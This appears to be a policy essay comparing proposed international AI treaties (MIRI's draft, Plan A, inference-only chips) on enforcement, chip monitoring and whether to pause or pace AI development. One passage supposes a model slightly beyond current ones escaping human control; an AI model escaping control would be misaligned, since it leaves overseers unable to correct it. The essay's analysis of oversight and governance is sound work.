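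Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement, known in the plan as Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, that lets each side disable the other's chips if the other breaks the deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China.

In the repeated game described earlier, this replaces R, the payoff from the contest after a breach, with a lower one. When T was 7, C was 3 and R was 1, a state complied only if d, the weight it gave to the next period, was at least 2/3. If the payoff after a breach were −1 instead, a d of 1/2 would be enough. But the injured side would get 1 from an ordinary race and −1 from mutual destruction, so it might prefer to race rather than carry out the threat. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes the result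 as a stalemate in which each side can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts the loss of its own.

Congress also seems very unlikely to let Beijing hold a switch for most American AI. A false alarm could destroy an enormous investment as well as the agreement.

The same post objects that Plan A has almost no procedures for making decisions. The ceiling is supposed to rise as fast as safety allows, but governments would constantly disagree about how fast that is, and a country that expected to benefit from the next increase would want it sooner. The Montreal Protocol's members could adjust their limits because they had agreed in advance on expert panels and a voting rule. Plan A would need something similar before it could work as a treaty.

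### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026 Fithian, Holliday and co-authors proposed that manufacturers limit production to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. This would build part of the restriction into the hardware.

Chips run a model by passing each question through its weights, the numbers learned in training. To train a model, they must also repeatedly calculate how each weight should change and share the results with one another. MIRI's researchers note that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. A manufacturer could therefore make training impractical by giving chips slow connections, or by storing the weights in memory that is slow to rewrite.

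Under an ordinary ban, a government that decides to cheat already owns the chips it needs and can start training the same day. If its chips could not train AI models, it would first have to design a training chip or revive an old design, manufacture it in quantity and install it. A new design commonly takes two years or more to reach mass production, and making chips from a finished design still takes months.

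Any time the follower needs to make chips is added to the response window. In Gan's example, two years into a pause, the follower can catch up in 5.74 months, which is too quick for affordable monitoring to deter. If it needed another 12 months to make chips, the window would be 17.74 months, and the monitoring needed for deterrence would fall by about two-thirds.

The extra time exists only if the old training chips are out of use. If a country had a million H100 chips and half of those still working failed every four years, its stock would take about 20 years to fall below the 29,000 needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. So the parties could not just stop making training chips and wait. The Washington naval treaty dealt with the same problem by naming the ships each navy could keep and setting deadlines for disposing of the rest.

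MIRI's certification rules would let owners hand in old chips for destruction or keep them in monitored sites with slow network cables. Slowing the connections would cost owners less than destroying the chips, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody could restore the faster connections. A gradual exchange of old chips for new ones might be the easiest option to accept, since companies could keep serving their customers.

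Limiting developers to inference-only chips would also not rule out reinforcement learning, a growing part of AI development. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that worked. Making the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the computation. A developer could make the attempts on legal chips and update the model on a small hidden stock of training chips, so inspectors would still need to find small stocks.

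### How the proposals compare

The entries for inference-only chips below assume that the parties have dealt with most of the old training chips.

| Question | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it survive a shift in relative power? | Partly: limits are equal, but vetoes stay with the founding powers | Partly: the ceiling is shared, but the leader must give up its lead | Partly: neither side can make training chips, but leftover stocks may be unequal |
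| Does it survive a rising cost of restraint? | Weakly: officials can grant exemptions | Better: the ceiling rises until 2035 | Weakly: old models stay in use, but no better ones arrive |
| Does it survive a change of government? | Uncertain: leaving risks an embargo or an attack | Uncertain: leaving puts a country's chips at risk | Best: a new government must make chips before it can train |
| Does it survive better algorithms? | For some years, if the research ban works | Until a hidden project needs too few chips | Until leftover chips are enough |
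| Is cheating found in time? | Probably at large sites, less surely at small ones | Probably, if the monitoring technology works | More probably, because a breach takes longer |
| Can the limits change without a new treaty? | Yes, if both great powers agree | In principle, but the procedure is missing | Tightening is possible; loosening takes new chips |

None of the schemes keeps relative power from changing outside AI. *Introducing Plan A* considers a case in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. The ratio of the American economy to China's would then grow by a factor of 1.25 each year, or by a factor of about nine over ten years. Plan A would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. Governments would then bargain over their models and the size of their economies, which would give them many more reasons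 to reopen the deal.

Under Plan A, the parties would give up the least, because companies could sell better models each year until 2035. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other activities that officials consider safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. But a government that wanted better general-purpose models would have to do without them for as long as the agreement lasted. The same would be true with inference-only chips, and the wait would continue even after both sides agreed to resume training, because nobody would have the training chips to start quickly.

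That slowness makes them the best protection against a change of government. A president who rejected the policy could order training chips on the first day but might not get many before the next election. The delay would give other countries time to negotiate or prepare. MIRI's draft and Plan A rely instead on threats, which a new leader may not believe. Kokotajlo's group assumes wise American leadership throughout its scenario, so the scenario is of little use in predicting what a hostile successor would do.

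Some of the tools needed for detection do not exist yet. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Monitoring under the MIRI researchers' draft could start sooner because it would use inspectors in person. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 290 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 100 days, so the draft bans some training runs that might not be detected.

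These ratings compare designs on paper, and the inference-only idea benefits from being narrow. Negotiators would have less to settle because on its own it barely covers who decides, how to punish a breach or when the restriction ends. In practice it would be more useful as one article in a wider treaty, because MIRI's limits and Plan A's ceiling would both be easier to enforce if most chips could not train AI models.

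### Pausing, pacing or stopping

The proposals also divide people who agree that AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, as MIRI's researchers note. But on 30 November 2026 he objected that a pause would be infeasible or undesirable. He favours pacing, which means slowing development without stopping it.

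A pause is often thought infeasible because a government that restrains its own companies may lose the lead to another country. Reciprocal limits would solve this problem only if each side could check the other. Checking is plausible because the supply chain for chips is narrow, as supporters of a pause point out. But MIRI's researchers concede that the political will is missing, and they propose starting with measures to build confidence and share information.

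The same rivalry can undermine attempts to pace AI development. In Gan's model, some rules that make American development safer raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe, because the country that is behind catches up when both countries' systems are already very powerful. Slowing down alone is therefore not always the safer choice.

A pause would also delay any benefits AI might bring. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that preventing technological progress has usually been a bad bet, but argues that a slower path could still bring enormous growth and medical advances in the 2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. This argument depends on that growth arriving, and it is a weaker defense of MIRI's draft, which might hold general-purpose AI near its present level for decades.

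Others, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, consider slowing down too weak. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. MIRI's researchers think even a five-year pause would reduce the risk but might not be enough. If a model slightly beyond the current ones could escape human control, slower progress would only postpone the disaster.

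Supporters of Plan A reply that long restrictions are dangerous too, because chips and algorithms keep improving, covert projects have more time, and agreements break down. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by a co-author of the plan, rates breakdown as a bigger risk than a covert project. Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" because the collapse of an agreement would release them all at once and could make AI progress far faster than if nobody had paused.

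A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose another year of safety research would cut the risk of an orderly restart by a share s. Suppose also that the agreement has a chance b of collapsing in that year, and that a restart after a collapse is k times as dangerous as an orderly one. For small values of s and b, another year is worth having if

s > b(k − 1).

If s is 20 percent and b is 5 percent, the pause should continue as long as k is below 5. If b is 10 percent, k has to be below 3.

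Forethought's examples fit this condition well. If AI has a 99 percent chance of destroying humanity anyway, a collapse can hardly make matters worse, since k is at most about 1.01. Continuing the pause is then an easy choice. If the chance is 10 percent, k could be as high as 10, and an agreement that later collapsed might do more harm than good.

Strong pessimism about AI therefore tends to favor a long halt, while strong pessimism about governments tends to favor pacing. But the chance of collapse depends partly on the agreement's design. Better terms could lower b, and limits on chip production could keep k from rising, so a well-drafted agreement could justify a longer pause than a fragile one.
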